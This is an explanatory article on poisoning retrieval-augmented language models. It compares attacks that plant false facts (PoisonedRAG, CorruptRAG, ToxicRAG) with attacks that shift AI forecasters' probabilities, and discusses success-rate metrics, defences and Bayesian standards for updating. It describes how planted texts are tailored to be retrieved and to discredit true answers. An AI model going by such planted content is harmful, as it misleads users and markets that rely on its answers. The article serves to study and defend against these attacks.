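# Shifting a forecast probability versus planting a false fact in retrieval-augmented models

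## Retrieval-based forecasters and what planted content can do to them

A retrieval-based forecaster uses one or more language models to answer questions about the future with a probability. Asked whether a mayor will win re-election, it searches for news, reads the results and gives a probability such as 60%. Strangers write most of the pages it reads, so anyone who publishes a false one has some chance of changing the forecast. Most research on planted text concerns factual questions, where the attacker wants the model to give one particular wrong answer. An attacker targeting a forecast needs to achieve less. If an invented report raises the probability from 60% to 70%, the attacker has already gained something, and the output may contain no false statements.

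### The Median Strategies polls

In August 2026 a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies posted three fabricated election polls online. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*, that the polls covered the Democratic primary for governor in Wisconsin, the governor's race in Nevada and the race for mayor of Los Angeles. The Los Angeles poll put the incumbent, Karen Bass, about 12 points ahead of city council member Nithya Raman. Bass's campaign shared it on social media and a newspaper covered it before the firm admitted making the polls up. The man behind the firm, a 21-year-old graduate, called the operation a social experiment.

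Even a genuine poll cannot establish who will win. The Wisconsin poll showed Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points, but Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). Bass also lost, conceding in November when she had 48% of the vote to Raman's 52%, with about three quarters of the expected ballots counted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nithya Raman defeats Bass to become next L.A. mayor* (2026).

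A poll can shift a forecast probability, and this one may have done so. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so the price can serve as a forecast. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) read a price of 0.8 as a probability of 80% in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a study of forecasting by language models. Peoples and colleagues found that the Kalshi price of a Bass victory rose from about 63 to about 65 cents within fifteen minutes of Median's post. Dayen, executive editor of the magazine The American Prospect, tracked prices over a longer period. He reported that they peaked at 67.2 cents on Kalshi and rose on Polymarket from 61 cents the day before the poll to 70 cents four days after it.

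Two cents is a small move, and other news could have reached the traders over several days. The burst of buying is better evidence than the price. Six minutes after the post, about twenty Polymarket accounts traded thousands of contracts in Bass's favour, in a market where the typical trade that week had been under $10. A Kalshi spokesman quoted in WYSO's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* said the markets had "barely reacted at all", though Kalshi has an obvious interest in saying so. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls produced no visible movement. A plausible reason in Wisconsin is that Hong was already the clear favourite, so a poll showing her ahead gave traders little new information.

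These reports concern people and prediction markets, and none describes an AI forecaster that read the polls or changed its forecast because of them. The affair still illustrates the case to be measured, in which a false document bears on a question without answering it. FiftyPlusOne, a site that collects polls, left these out of its database after it asked Median for missing details and got no reply. But its head of research told the Associated Press that a firm with plausible answers might have got through. Whether an automated forecaster has a comparable check depends on how it finds and reads its sources.

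### How a language model looks things up

A language model learns from text that somebody collected before a certain date, and it has no knowledge of later events. Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual remedy. It works in this order:

1. A user asks a question.
2. A program searches a collection of documents, which may be a company's files, an encyclopedia, a news archive or the open web, and ranks them by how well they match the question.
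3. The program copies the best matches into the model's context, meaning the text that the model reads before it answers.
4. The model writes an answer from the question, the documents and whatever it learned in training.

A retrieval-augmented model searches for documents and uses them to answer a question. A planted document can mislead the model only if the search returns it and the model then follows it. Because the search ranks documents by how well they match the question, a false page that directly addresses the question can rank above a true page that mentions it in passing, unless the builder has added a separate check on where pages come from.

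### From a question to a probability

Forecasters add several steps to this basic design. Later work most often follows the version in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its models are now old, but the order of its steps is still a good guide.

The system receives a yes/no question with some background, the rules for deciding the outcome and the relevant dates. A language model turns this into search queries, some based on the question itself and others on sub-questions. For an election, the direct queries cover polling data, while the sub-questions lead to queries about campaign finances or the state of the economy. The system sends the queries to news services, and a cheaper model rates each article for relevance from its title and first 250 words. The system discards articles with low ratings, and the cheaper model summarises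 the rest. The fifteen most relevant summaries go to the models that make the forecast.

The system prompts its main model to restate the question, list reasons the event may or may not happen, weigh them and make an initial forecast, then check that forecast for overconfidence and against how often such events have happened before. It collects six forecasts, three from a standard version of GPT-4 and three from a version further trained on good forecasts. It combines them with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

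Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built a version of the same pipeline on small open models. It samples five forecasts and takes the median, the middle value. If the five are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.90, the average is 0.48 but the median is 0.40, because the one extreme forecast doesn't pull it up. Taking the median is useful protection against a model that occasionally reasons badly, but much weaker protection against a planted article, because all five forecasts come from the same set of summaries. A persuasive article may well skew all five in the same direction, which would skew the median too.

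Halawi and colleagues added the relevance rating to keep off-topic articles from misleading the model, and it is a sensible filter for that purpose. But it does not test whether an article is true, so an invented poll of the Los Angeles race would still count as highly relevant to the question of who will win.

Builders can't simply leave out the news, either. In an ablation test, Halawi and colleagues found that a standard GPT-4 made clearly worse forecasts without the retrieved articles. Retrieval improves forecasts by letting articles change them, which also allows a planted article to change them.

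Current systems follow the same general plan but read much more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the leading system of July 2026, built by Cassi AI, as a pipeline that generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves results, and filters them for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking a commercial forecaster from FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8, and cited 212 sources. A planted article would have been one of those 212 sources, compared with one of fifteen summaries in the 2024 system. Reading more sources may dilute the effect of a planted article, but it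 also gives the system more chances to pick up something false.

### Base rate, calibration and Brier score

Three terms come up whenever somebody measures a forecaster, attacked or not.

The base rate is how often events of the same kind happen, which makes it a natural starting probability. Lu and Zhang used 500 questions with known outcomes from forecasting platforms, and 15% had resolved "yes". For someone who knew nothing else about a question in that set, 0.15 would be a good starting forecast.

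Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 events, about 30 of them should occur. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, not a single one. Before anyone had planted any content, the strongest forecaster in Lu and Zhang's study gave those same 500 questions an average probability of 39%, but only 15% came true.

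The Brier score measures single forecasts. With $f$ for the forecast and $o$ for the outcome, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. Lower scores are better, and researchers report the average over many questions. A forecaster that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score rewards honesty because a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% gets the best expected score by giving 30%.

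An average Brier score means little without the questions behind it. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the human crowd, on 914 questions. Lu and Zhang's best forecaster scored 0.184, which looks almost as good. But on their questions a constant forecast of 0.15 scores 0.127:

$$0.15 \times (0.15 - 1)^2 + 0.85 \times (0.15 - 0)^2 \approx 0.127$$

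A rule that ignores the news would have beaten their forecaster, and market prices, at 0.074, beat both. Their attack results may not apply to stronger forecasters, which may respond differently to planted news.

### How good AI forecasters are now, and who uses them

The best retrieval-based forecasters are now very good. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, though its human data date from 2024 and the comparison relies on extrapolation. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treated the matter as settled for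 ordinary questions about whether something will happen, but still open for conditional and long-range questions.

Hedge funds are the quickest buyers, one founder told AFP in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Another company, Mantic, has worked for the British government and has customers who use its forecasts in trading decisions. Some people therefore have money or policy that depends on these forecasts, and others would profit from changing them. The rankings measure accuracy on the news as it comes, so a forecaster could rank first and still be easy to manipulate.

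### A target answer or a direction

In a factoid attack, an attacker plants text so that a retrieval-augmented model gives a chosen false answer to a factual question. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early and influential study of this attack, reports the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the model gives the attacker's answer. In a forecast-shifting attack, the attacker plants text to move a forecaster's probability in a chosen direction. Lu and Zhang describe the attacker's objective as "not a specific string but a direction", and they consider a shift of 0.2 already valuable to a market manipulator. Shifts are measured from the clean forecast, the one the system makes with nothing planted.

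| | Factoid attack | Forecast-shifting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Who won the last election for mayor? | Will the mayor win the next one? |
| The attacker wants | One chosen false answer | A higher probability, or a lower one |
| Partial success | Little or none: the model gives that answer or it does not | Any movement the right way |
| The truth | Known on the day of the attack | Unknown until the event |
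| Basic measure | Share of questions with the attacker's answer | Attacked forecast minus clean forecast |

The row on truth is harder to apply than it may seem. A tester can immediately mark a model wrong for naming the wrong winner of a past election. But if a forecaster raises Bass's chance of winning from 60% to 70% in August, nobody can mark the 70% wrong at that point. Even her defeat in November does not quite prove it wrong, since things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

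Changing the forecast in response to a planted article is not always a mistake. A genuine poll with Bass 12 points ahead would have been a reason to raise her chances, by an amount that depends on how much more probable such a poll is if she is going to win than if she is going to lose. A forecaster that cannot tell the fake from a genuine poll, and moves by that amount, has reasoned correctly from a false premise. One that jumps to 95% has also overreacted to the content, and would have done the same with a real poll. A raw shift can therefore combine two mistakes, being deceived about the source and overreacting to the content, and a tester has to separate them to know which one a forecaster is making. The design of *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) allows for this. It pairs a single fabricated article with each of 183 stock questions and 308 prediction-market questions, and uses a genuine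 article instead on a further group of questions.

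## What the success rate of a fact-planting attack measures

*PoisonedRAG*, which first circulated in 2024 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, reports an attack success rate of about 90% with five planted texts per question in collections of millions of texts. This rate applies to those conditions and is much narrower than the chance that a false page on the web will fool a model. Later studies kept the name of the measure but changed the number of planted texts, the collections and the definition of success, so a 90% rate in one study can describe a quite different event from a 90% rate in another.

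### Found, then followed

*PoisonedRAG* sets two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text is among the few that the search returns for the question. The generation condition is that the text leads the model to give the target answer, the false answer the attacker chose. The working test for the generation condition is whether a model gives the target answer when it reads only the planted text.

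The attack success rate covers both conditions at once. For $M$ attacked questions,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer}_i = \text{target}_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the model's answer to question $i$ matches the target and 0 if it does not. Nothing between 0 and 1 is possible for a single question.

The researchers also tried planted texts that met only one of the conditions. On one set of questions, texts that matched the question closely but made no false claim filled every place in the search results, and the target answer appeared 3% of the time. Texts that made the false claim but weren't tailored to the search took about half the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. Texts that met both conditions had a 97% success rate. On another set, the untailored false texts did just as well as the tailored ones because the search found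 nearly all of them anyway. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the search failed to retrieve the text or the model received it and still didn't give the target answer.

### The questions, the false answers and the headline rates

*PoisonedRAG* used three public question sets, each with its own collection of texts: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5.2 million, also from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million from web pages). The researchers drew 100 questions at random from each set, in ten batches of ten. They used only closed questions (those with one specific factual answer), such as who wrote the theme for *Mission: Impossible*. They then used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question and checked by hand that it differed from the true one.

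The attack planted five texts for each question, and the search passed the five best matches to the model. The table gives the success rates for an attacker who knows the question's wording but has no access to the search program or the model.

| Model answering | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
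| LLaMA-2 7B | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Vicuna 7B | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Vicuna 13B | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Vicuna 33B | 91% | 96% | 89% |

All these models are now old, and the differences between their success rates are small for a sample of 100 questions. With that many questions, a rate near 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way from the random choice of questions alone.

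With nothing planted, the default system, built on PaLM 2, answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly, 80% of the HotpotQA items and 83% of the MS-MARCO items. The attack's success rate measures how often the system gives the attacker's answer, not how far accuracy falls from these rates. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 97 of 100 questions, but the system had answered only 70 correctly without it. At least 27 of the successes therefore came on questions the system was already failing to answer correctly, where the attack replaced a different error or an "I don't know" with the attacker's answer. Reading the 97% as a drop in accuracy would overestimate the damage.

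A more useful baseline would be how often the target answer appears with nothing planted. The nearest figure comes from the texts that made no false claim, which produced the target on 2% to 6% of questions. Those texts had crowded out the genuine ones, so this wasn't a clean run, but it suggests that accidental matches are rare. The attacker picks one wrong answer in advance, and a question about a composer's name has many, so a model that errs on its own is unlikely to give that one. Accidental matches are more likely when a question has few possible answers. One of the sampled questions is whether all private schools in America have uniforms, and a system that gets this wrong with nothing planted has probably given the attacker's answer.

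Fixing the answer also makes the measure strict in one respect. If the planted texts lead the model to name a third composer, the attack counts as a failure, even though the user still gets a false answer.

### When planted texts fill the context

Planting five texts when the model reads five affects the headline figure more than any other choice. On HotpotQA, virtually every text the model read was planted. The average was 4.8 out of five on Natural Questions and about 4.5 on MS-MARCO. The model also had instructions to answer from the supplied texts and, if they didn't contain the answer, to say so. A model that followed those instructions would give the false answer if all five texts made the same false claim. Much of the 90% therefore measures how reliably models follow instructions when nearly all the evidence is false.

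*PoisonedRAG* tested this directly by fixing how many of the five texts were planted.

| Planted texts among the five read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

One planted text among four genuine ones succeeded about half the time, which is still worrying but far below 97%. Dilution had a similar effect when the model read more texts. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 41% of the time with five planted texts among fifty, compared with 99% when the model read only five texts.

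The attack's success also depends on whether the search finds the planted texts. When GPT-4 reworded each question before the search, success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO, partly because the search found fewer of those texts. The researchers also attacked an agent, a model that decides what to search for and can search several times. The attack succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three question sets. These rates were the lowest among the three applications the paper tested, and the agent is closer to a working forecaster than the basic system is.

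### How a scorer recognises the target answer

Measuring the success rate requires deciding whether a reply such as "The CEO is Tim Cook" matches the target "Tim Cook". *PoisonedRAG* counted a match whenever the target answer appeared in the model's reply. The researchers then checked the replies to the Natural Questions items by hand. String matching gave a success rate of 97% for both PaLM 2 and GPT-4, while checking by hand gave 98% for PaLM 2 and 92% for GPT-4. In one reply, GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality. String matching counted this as a success. It can also miss real successes, for instance when the model writes "two" and the target is "2".

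Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, pointed to a worse case, in which string matching counts "I do not know" as a success because it contains the target answer "no". They used a language model as the judge instead and checked it against human readers on MS-MARCO. For one version of the attack, string matching gave a success rate of 58%, the judge 69% and the human readers 73%. All three scored the same replies, so the 15-point spread came from the choice of scorer alone. String matching would overstate the rate in their example but understated it in this check, so its results can be too high or too low.

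### One planted text per question

Zhang and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to let an attacker plant five texts for every question. They looked at the top five search results for 50 ordinary questions, with nothing planted, and found that for most questions fewer than three results supported the correct answer. Five planted texts would outnumber those results. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants a single text that presents the true answer as outdated or mistaken and the false answer as its replacement.

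The CorruptRAG experiments used the same three full collections and five-text context, and tested four GPT models on 100 closed questions per set. CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, depending on the model, the question set and which of two versions of the text was planted. The *PoisonedRAG* attack, cut down to one text, succeeded on 52% to 83%. The search still found that text for at least 97% of questions, so the lower success rate came almost entirely from the generation stage.

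Both studies tested GPT-3.5, so their results can be roughly compared. *PoisonedRAG* reports success rates of 92%, 98% and 89% on the three sets with five planted texts. Zhang and colleagues found 54%, 60% and 55% with one planted text. The questions and the scoring differ, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. But the language-model judge gave this attack higher success rates than the other scoring method did, so the difference in scoring probably doesn't explain the drop.

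Success doesn't depend only on the number of planted texts, though, since CorruptRAG reached high rates with one. Its success hardly changed as the number of texts the model read rose from five to thirty. When the researchers added five texts supporting the true answer to each question and let the model read ten, CorruptRAG still succeeded on 72% to 81% of questions, while the one-text version of *PoisonedRAG* dropped to between 1% and 17%. When outnumbered, a false claim mostly fails on its own but seems to succeed if the planted text also gives a reason to disregard the other evidence.

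### ToxicRAG and its small collections

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also allowed one planted text per question, in this case a false account of how the accepted answer came to change. Under its stricter definition, an attack succeeds only if a language-model judge finds that the attacked answer adopts the target and the clean answer did not. This avoids the private-school problem, because answers that were already wrong in the attacker's favour no longer count as successes. Of the four studies, only this one measures success by comparing each attacked answer with a clean one.

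ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions items, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA items and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO items, across four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, mainly because the collections differed. The researchers indexed only the genuine passages linked to their sampled questions: 115–127 for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. They then added 100 planted texts, one for each question. On Natural Questions, the planted texts were almost as numerous as the genuine ones and made up 47% of what the model read. Since each question had only one planted text of its own, more than half of the planted texts it read must have been written for other questions, and they took up places that genuine evidence might have filled.

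The attack's success rate on MS-MARCO is low, at 61% to 63%, because the search often missed the planted texts, not because the models resisted them. At least one planted text reached the model for only 66% of questions. If the attack never succeeded without one, it succeeded on more than 90% of those questions.

The same attack can have very different success rates in different laboratories. The version of CorruptRAG built from a fixed template had a success rate of 84% to 98% in its own paper, but 28% to 58% when Lu and colleagues ran it. The two studies used different models, search programs, collections, judges and definitions of success, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the drop.

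The ToxicRAG results are also single runs, and the researchers warn that different attacks may have faced different questions. These limits appear to matter, because with Llama 3 8B and the default search program, ToxicRAG scores 88% on Natural Questions in the main comparison but 71% in a later test of search programs that lists the same settings. The 17-point gap is larger than randomly drawing 100 questions would usually produce, and more than three times ToxicRAG's five-point lead over its nearest rival with that model.

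### Requiring the true answer to be absent

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, went back to five planted texts and a context of five, on the full HotpotQA and Natural Questions collections. They score an attack as successful only if the target answer appears in the reply and the true answer does not. If $T$ is 1 when the target appears and $R$ is 1 when the true answer appears,

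$$\text{strict success} = T \times (1 - R)$$

Under this rule, GPT-4's reply about the alternate universe would count as a failed attack, as it should. A reply that gives the attacker's answer but adds that older sources name somebody else would also count as a failure, even though it would mislead a reader. The rule suits attacks whose texts never mention the true answer, and Chen and colleagues designed theirs that way. It could understate the success of an attack like CorruptRAG, whose planted text names both answers and can lead the model to repeat both.

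On HotpotQA, with no defence, their new attack succeeded on 90% to 92% of questions across three open-weight models, and their rerun of *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 89% to 91%. The original paper reported 93% to 99% on the same collection. The strict rule may explain some of the difference, but the models and the program that wrote the planted texts also differed. Even when the model reads five planted texts and no genuine ones, its reply can still include the true answer, and the attack then counts as a failure. The model may know the true answer from training, and some of the original *PoisonedRAG* texts mentioned it.

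Success rates this close to 100% can't show which attack is stronger. The two attacks looked equal until Chen and colleagues added defences. Against TrustRAG, a defence that groups similar retrieved texts and discards suspicious clusters, *PoisonedRAG* averaged 2% and the new attack 29%. Across the eight defences they tried on HotpotQA, success for the *PoisonedRAG* texts ranged from 2% to 96%, although the questions and planted texts stayed the same. A success rate therefore depends on the whole system, including any filter between the search and the model.

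### Which rates can be compared

The table compares the four designs. In each, the model normally reads five texts. The success rates are for attacks made without access to the search program and with no defence in place.

| Study | Planted per question | Genuine texts in the collection | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | The target appears in the reply | 88–99% |
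| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | A judge model finds the target in the reply | 84–98% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | A judge model finds that the reply adopts the target and the clean answer did not | 61–91% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 and 5.2 million | The target appears and the true answer does not | 90–92% (HotpotQA) |

The safest comparisons are between attacks within one study, provided that they faced the same questions. Chen and colleagues ensured this for their two main attacks by fixing the questions and target answers in advance, but Lu and colleagues did not. The two *PoisonedRAG* results on the full HotpotQA collection come from different studies, but their designs are similar enough to show that the attack still works on newer models. A difference of a few points between them means little. CorruptRAG, in the second row of the table, is a stronger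 attack than the one in the first row despite its slightly lower range, because it used only a fifth as much planted text. The ToxicRAG row should not be compared with the others.

### Confidence, and movement short of the target

All four definitions count each of the model's replies as either a success or a failure for the attack. Suppose a model has a 90% probability of giving the true answer and a 5% probability of giving the target, and one planted text changes these to 55% and 40%. If the system reports the most probable answer, the reply is still correct and the attack counts as a failure. On another question, the model starts at 48% for the true answer and 47% for the target, and a planted text swaps the two figures. That attack counts as a success, although it changed each probability by only one percentage point.

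*PoisonedRAG* provides one piece of indirect evidence about how confident models are in the planted answer. Its main tests used a low temperature, at which a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. The tests were repeated at a temperature of 1, at which a model draws its answers more nearly in proportion to their probabilities. If the false answer had been only slightly more probable than the alternatives, the success rate should have dropped. On Natural Questions, it stayed at 97% for PaLM 2 and went from 97% to 98% for GPT-4, so the models seem to have put most of their probability on the false answer. But the contexts in these tests consisted almost entirely of planted text, so one would expect a confident answer. The result doesn't show how confident a model is after reading one false text among several genuine ones, which is the more likely situation for a forecaster.

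The success rate does not distinguish between kinds of failed attack. When one planted text in five succeeds on 48% of questions, the other 52% could be correct answers given without hesitation, correct answers with a new note of doubt, refusals or unrelated errors. This matters little for a factual question, since a user who still reads "Andrew Lloyd Webber" has the right name, but it matters a great deal for a forecast. A planted report that raised every forecast in a set from 20% to 40% would score zero under any rule that requires the model to answer "yes". It would also score zero on a reversal rate, which counts only forecasts that cross to the attacker's side.

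## Working out how far a report should move a forecast

To tell whether a forecaster overreacted to a planted report, a tester needs to know how far the same report would have moved a sound forecaster's probability. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability given new evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. A 20% chance has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

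$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{event will happen})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{event will not happen})}$$

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. A 20% chance has odds of 0.25, and a 40% chance has odds of 0.67, about 2.7 times as high. A forecaster should therefore move from 20% to 40% on a report that is about 2.7 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The same shift is too large for a weaker report.

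In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), Schum and Martin used this ratio to measure the strength of evidence in court, with guilt and innocence as the two possibilities. A ratio above 1 favours guilt and a ratio below 1 favours innocence. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless because it would turn up equally often either way. An article can be long, well written and on topic and still have a ratio of 1, in which case it should not move the forecast.

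### The base rate sets how much evidence a forecast needs

The same evidence leads to different final probabilities depending on the starting forecast. The table gives the likelihood ratio that would bring each starting forecast to 0.50.

| Starting forecast | Starting odds | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 2.3 |

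In Lu and Zhang's question set, 15% of events happened, so a forecaster starting from that base rate would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.7 to reach a forecast of 50%. A report with a ratio of 3 should raise a forecast of 0.30 to 0.56, but a forecast of 0.05 only to 0.14. A reversal rate would count only the first change, although the evidence is equally strong in both cases. Two studies with different starting forecasts can therefore report different reversal rates for equally persuasive articles.

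Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

$$\ln(\text{new odds}) = \ln(\text{old odds}) + \ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

The logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, and the amount a report adds to it is the log-odds shift. A report with a ratio of 4 adds 1.39 whatever the starting point. The same report raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.31, 0.50 to 0.80, and 0.90 to 0.97, which are shifts of 0.21, 0.30 and 0.07. The log-odds shift is useful as a score because it measures how strongly a forecaster treated the evidence, regardless of the starting probability.

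### The report and the event it describes

A forecaster reads an article claiming that two companies have agreed on a price, but never observes the agreement itself. Schum and Martin used one symbol for an event and another for a witness's statement that it occurred, and they blamed earlier confusion about the value of testimony on the failure to separate the two. In their example, a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene of the crime. A juror has to judge first whether the defendant really was there, which depends on the witness's credibility, and then how strongly being there points to guilt. Longer chains of inference are common. If the witness saw only the defendant's car, the juror must also judge whether the defendant came with it.

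The following example uses invented numbers. A forecaster estimates the probability that two companies will announce a merger by the end of the year. Its starting forecast, or prior, is 0.10. A genuine news report of advanced talks appears with probability 0.60 if a merger is coming and 0.05 if not. The second probability is above zero because talks sometimes collapse after reporters hear of them. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12. If the forecaster could be sure a report was genuine, its odds would rise from 0.11 to 1.33 and its forecast from 0.10 to 0.57.

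Now suppose that fabricated reports also circulate. There is a 10% chance that somebody publishes one, whether or not a merger is coming, and the forecaster can't distinguish it from a genuine report. The forecaster finds a report unless both kinds are missing, so the two probabilities become:

$$P(\text{report} \mid \text{merger}) = 1 - 0.40 \times 0.90 = 0.64$$

$$P(\text{report} \mid \text{no merger}) = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.145$$

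The ratio falls from 12 to 4.4, and the forecast should be 0.33.

A 10% chance of fabrication may seem too small to matter this much. But genuine reports are rare when no merger is coming, so fabrications nearly triple the chance of seeing a report in that case, from 5% to 14.5%. When a merger is coming, they raise it only from 60% to 64%. The correct forecast is sensitive to the fabrication rate even when that rate is low:

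| Chance of a fabricated report | Likelihood ratio | Correct forecast from a prior of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 10.2 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 6.4 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.14 |

These figures hold only if fake reports are equally common whether or not a merger is coming. Fakes could be more common when no merger is coming, because somebody who has bet on a merger that is already on course has little need for one. If the chance of a fake report is 5% before a merger and 15% otherwise, the correct forecast drops to 0.26.

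The prior of 0.10 is the forecast before any search. A forecaster that searches and finds no report should go below it, to about 0.04, because a report would probably have appeared if a merger were coming. A clean run, in which nothing is planted, produces this lower figure. The correct shift between the clean and attacked runs is therefore from 0.04 to 0.33, which is larger than the shift from the prior. A tester who mistook the clean forecast for the prior would expect too little movement.

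### Five copies of one report

Suppose five websites carry the merger report, and four of them copied it from the fifth. If the story would spread this way whether it was true or false, the copies add no evidence, and the correct forecast is still 0.33. A forecaster that treated the five pages as independent would multiply its odds by 4.4 five times and arrive at more than 0.99.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when the reports are independent given the outcome, meaning that once the outcome is known, seeing one report doesn't change the probability of seeing another. Two newsrooms that each found the story independently might come close to meeting this condition. If the chance of fabrication was also independent for each, their two reports would justify a forecast of 0.68. If one attacker wrote the articles on two websites, the reports are not independent, however different they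 look.

Schum and Martin distinguished two ways in which testimony can be redundant. Two witnesses may report the same event. The second then usually adds nothing if the first is perfectly credible, but can add a good deal if the first had a poor view. Two witnesses may also report different events, one of which makes the other very probable. For example, a witness who found the defendant's coat at the scene adds little to a believable witness who saw the defendant there. Planted articles can overlap in this second way without sharing a sentence. One might describe a board meeting and another the hiring of a bank to finance the deal, but if both are based on the same invented talks, they are still close to one piece of evidence.

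People find it hard to judge how far a report should move a forecast. In Schum and Martin's experiments, participants combining a lot of evidence in their heads counted redundant testimony twice and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as corroboration. These inconsistencies disappeared when they judged the logical details of the same evidence step by step. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) describe a related error in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. People tend to be more confident in predictions based on overlapping information than in those based on unrelated information, because overlapping information looks more consistent. But when sources are of equal quality, unrelated ones allow more accurate predictions.

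Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a version of a forecaster that adds up log-likelihood ratios as it searches, using a language model's ratings to estimate them. Because search results overlap, it multiplies each log ratio by a discount. In an exploratory test on 80 questions, a discount of 0.35 gave the most accurate forecasts, so each search result counted for about a third of its estimated weight. Murphy chose the discount and measured accuracy on the same questions, so it might not suit other questions.

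A uniform discount is also flawed because it reduces the weight of the first report as much as that of the fifth. In the merger example, a discount of 0.35 would give a forecast of 0.16 after one report and 0.60 after five copies, but the correct forecast is 0.33 in both cases. An attacker could still gain by publishing more copies. The forecaster would do better to work out which pages share an origin and count each origin once.

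### Why zero movement is the wrong standard

A sound forecaster that can't check a planted article should move its forecast partway, to 0.33 in the merger example. If it ignored the article, it would also have to ignore genuine reports that look the same.

Among the cases in which the forecaster finds a report, a merger follows 33% of the time. A forecaster that gives 0.33 in all of them has an expected Brier score of 0.221, where lower is better. One that ignores every report and stays at 0.10 scores 0.273, and one that believes every report and gives 0.57 scores 0.280. With these numbers, ignoring every report is almost as bad as believing all of them. A test that adds only fabricated articles would not measure the loss of accuracy from ignoring reports, and a forecaster that never responds to anything would score best on it.

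When a system filters out fabricated reports more effectively, the reports that remain should move its forecast further. Suppose a filter removes four out of five fabricated reports and lets every genuine one through. The chance that a fabrication reaches the forecaster falls from 10% to 2%, so a report that passes the filter deserves more trust, and the correct forecast after reading it rises to 0.49. The few fabrications that pass should also move the forecast further than they would have without the filter. A large shift after a successful attack therefore does not by itself show that a system is faulty, because its filter may stop most attacks.

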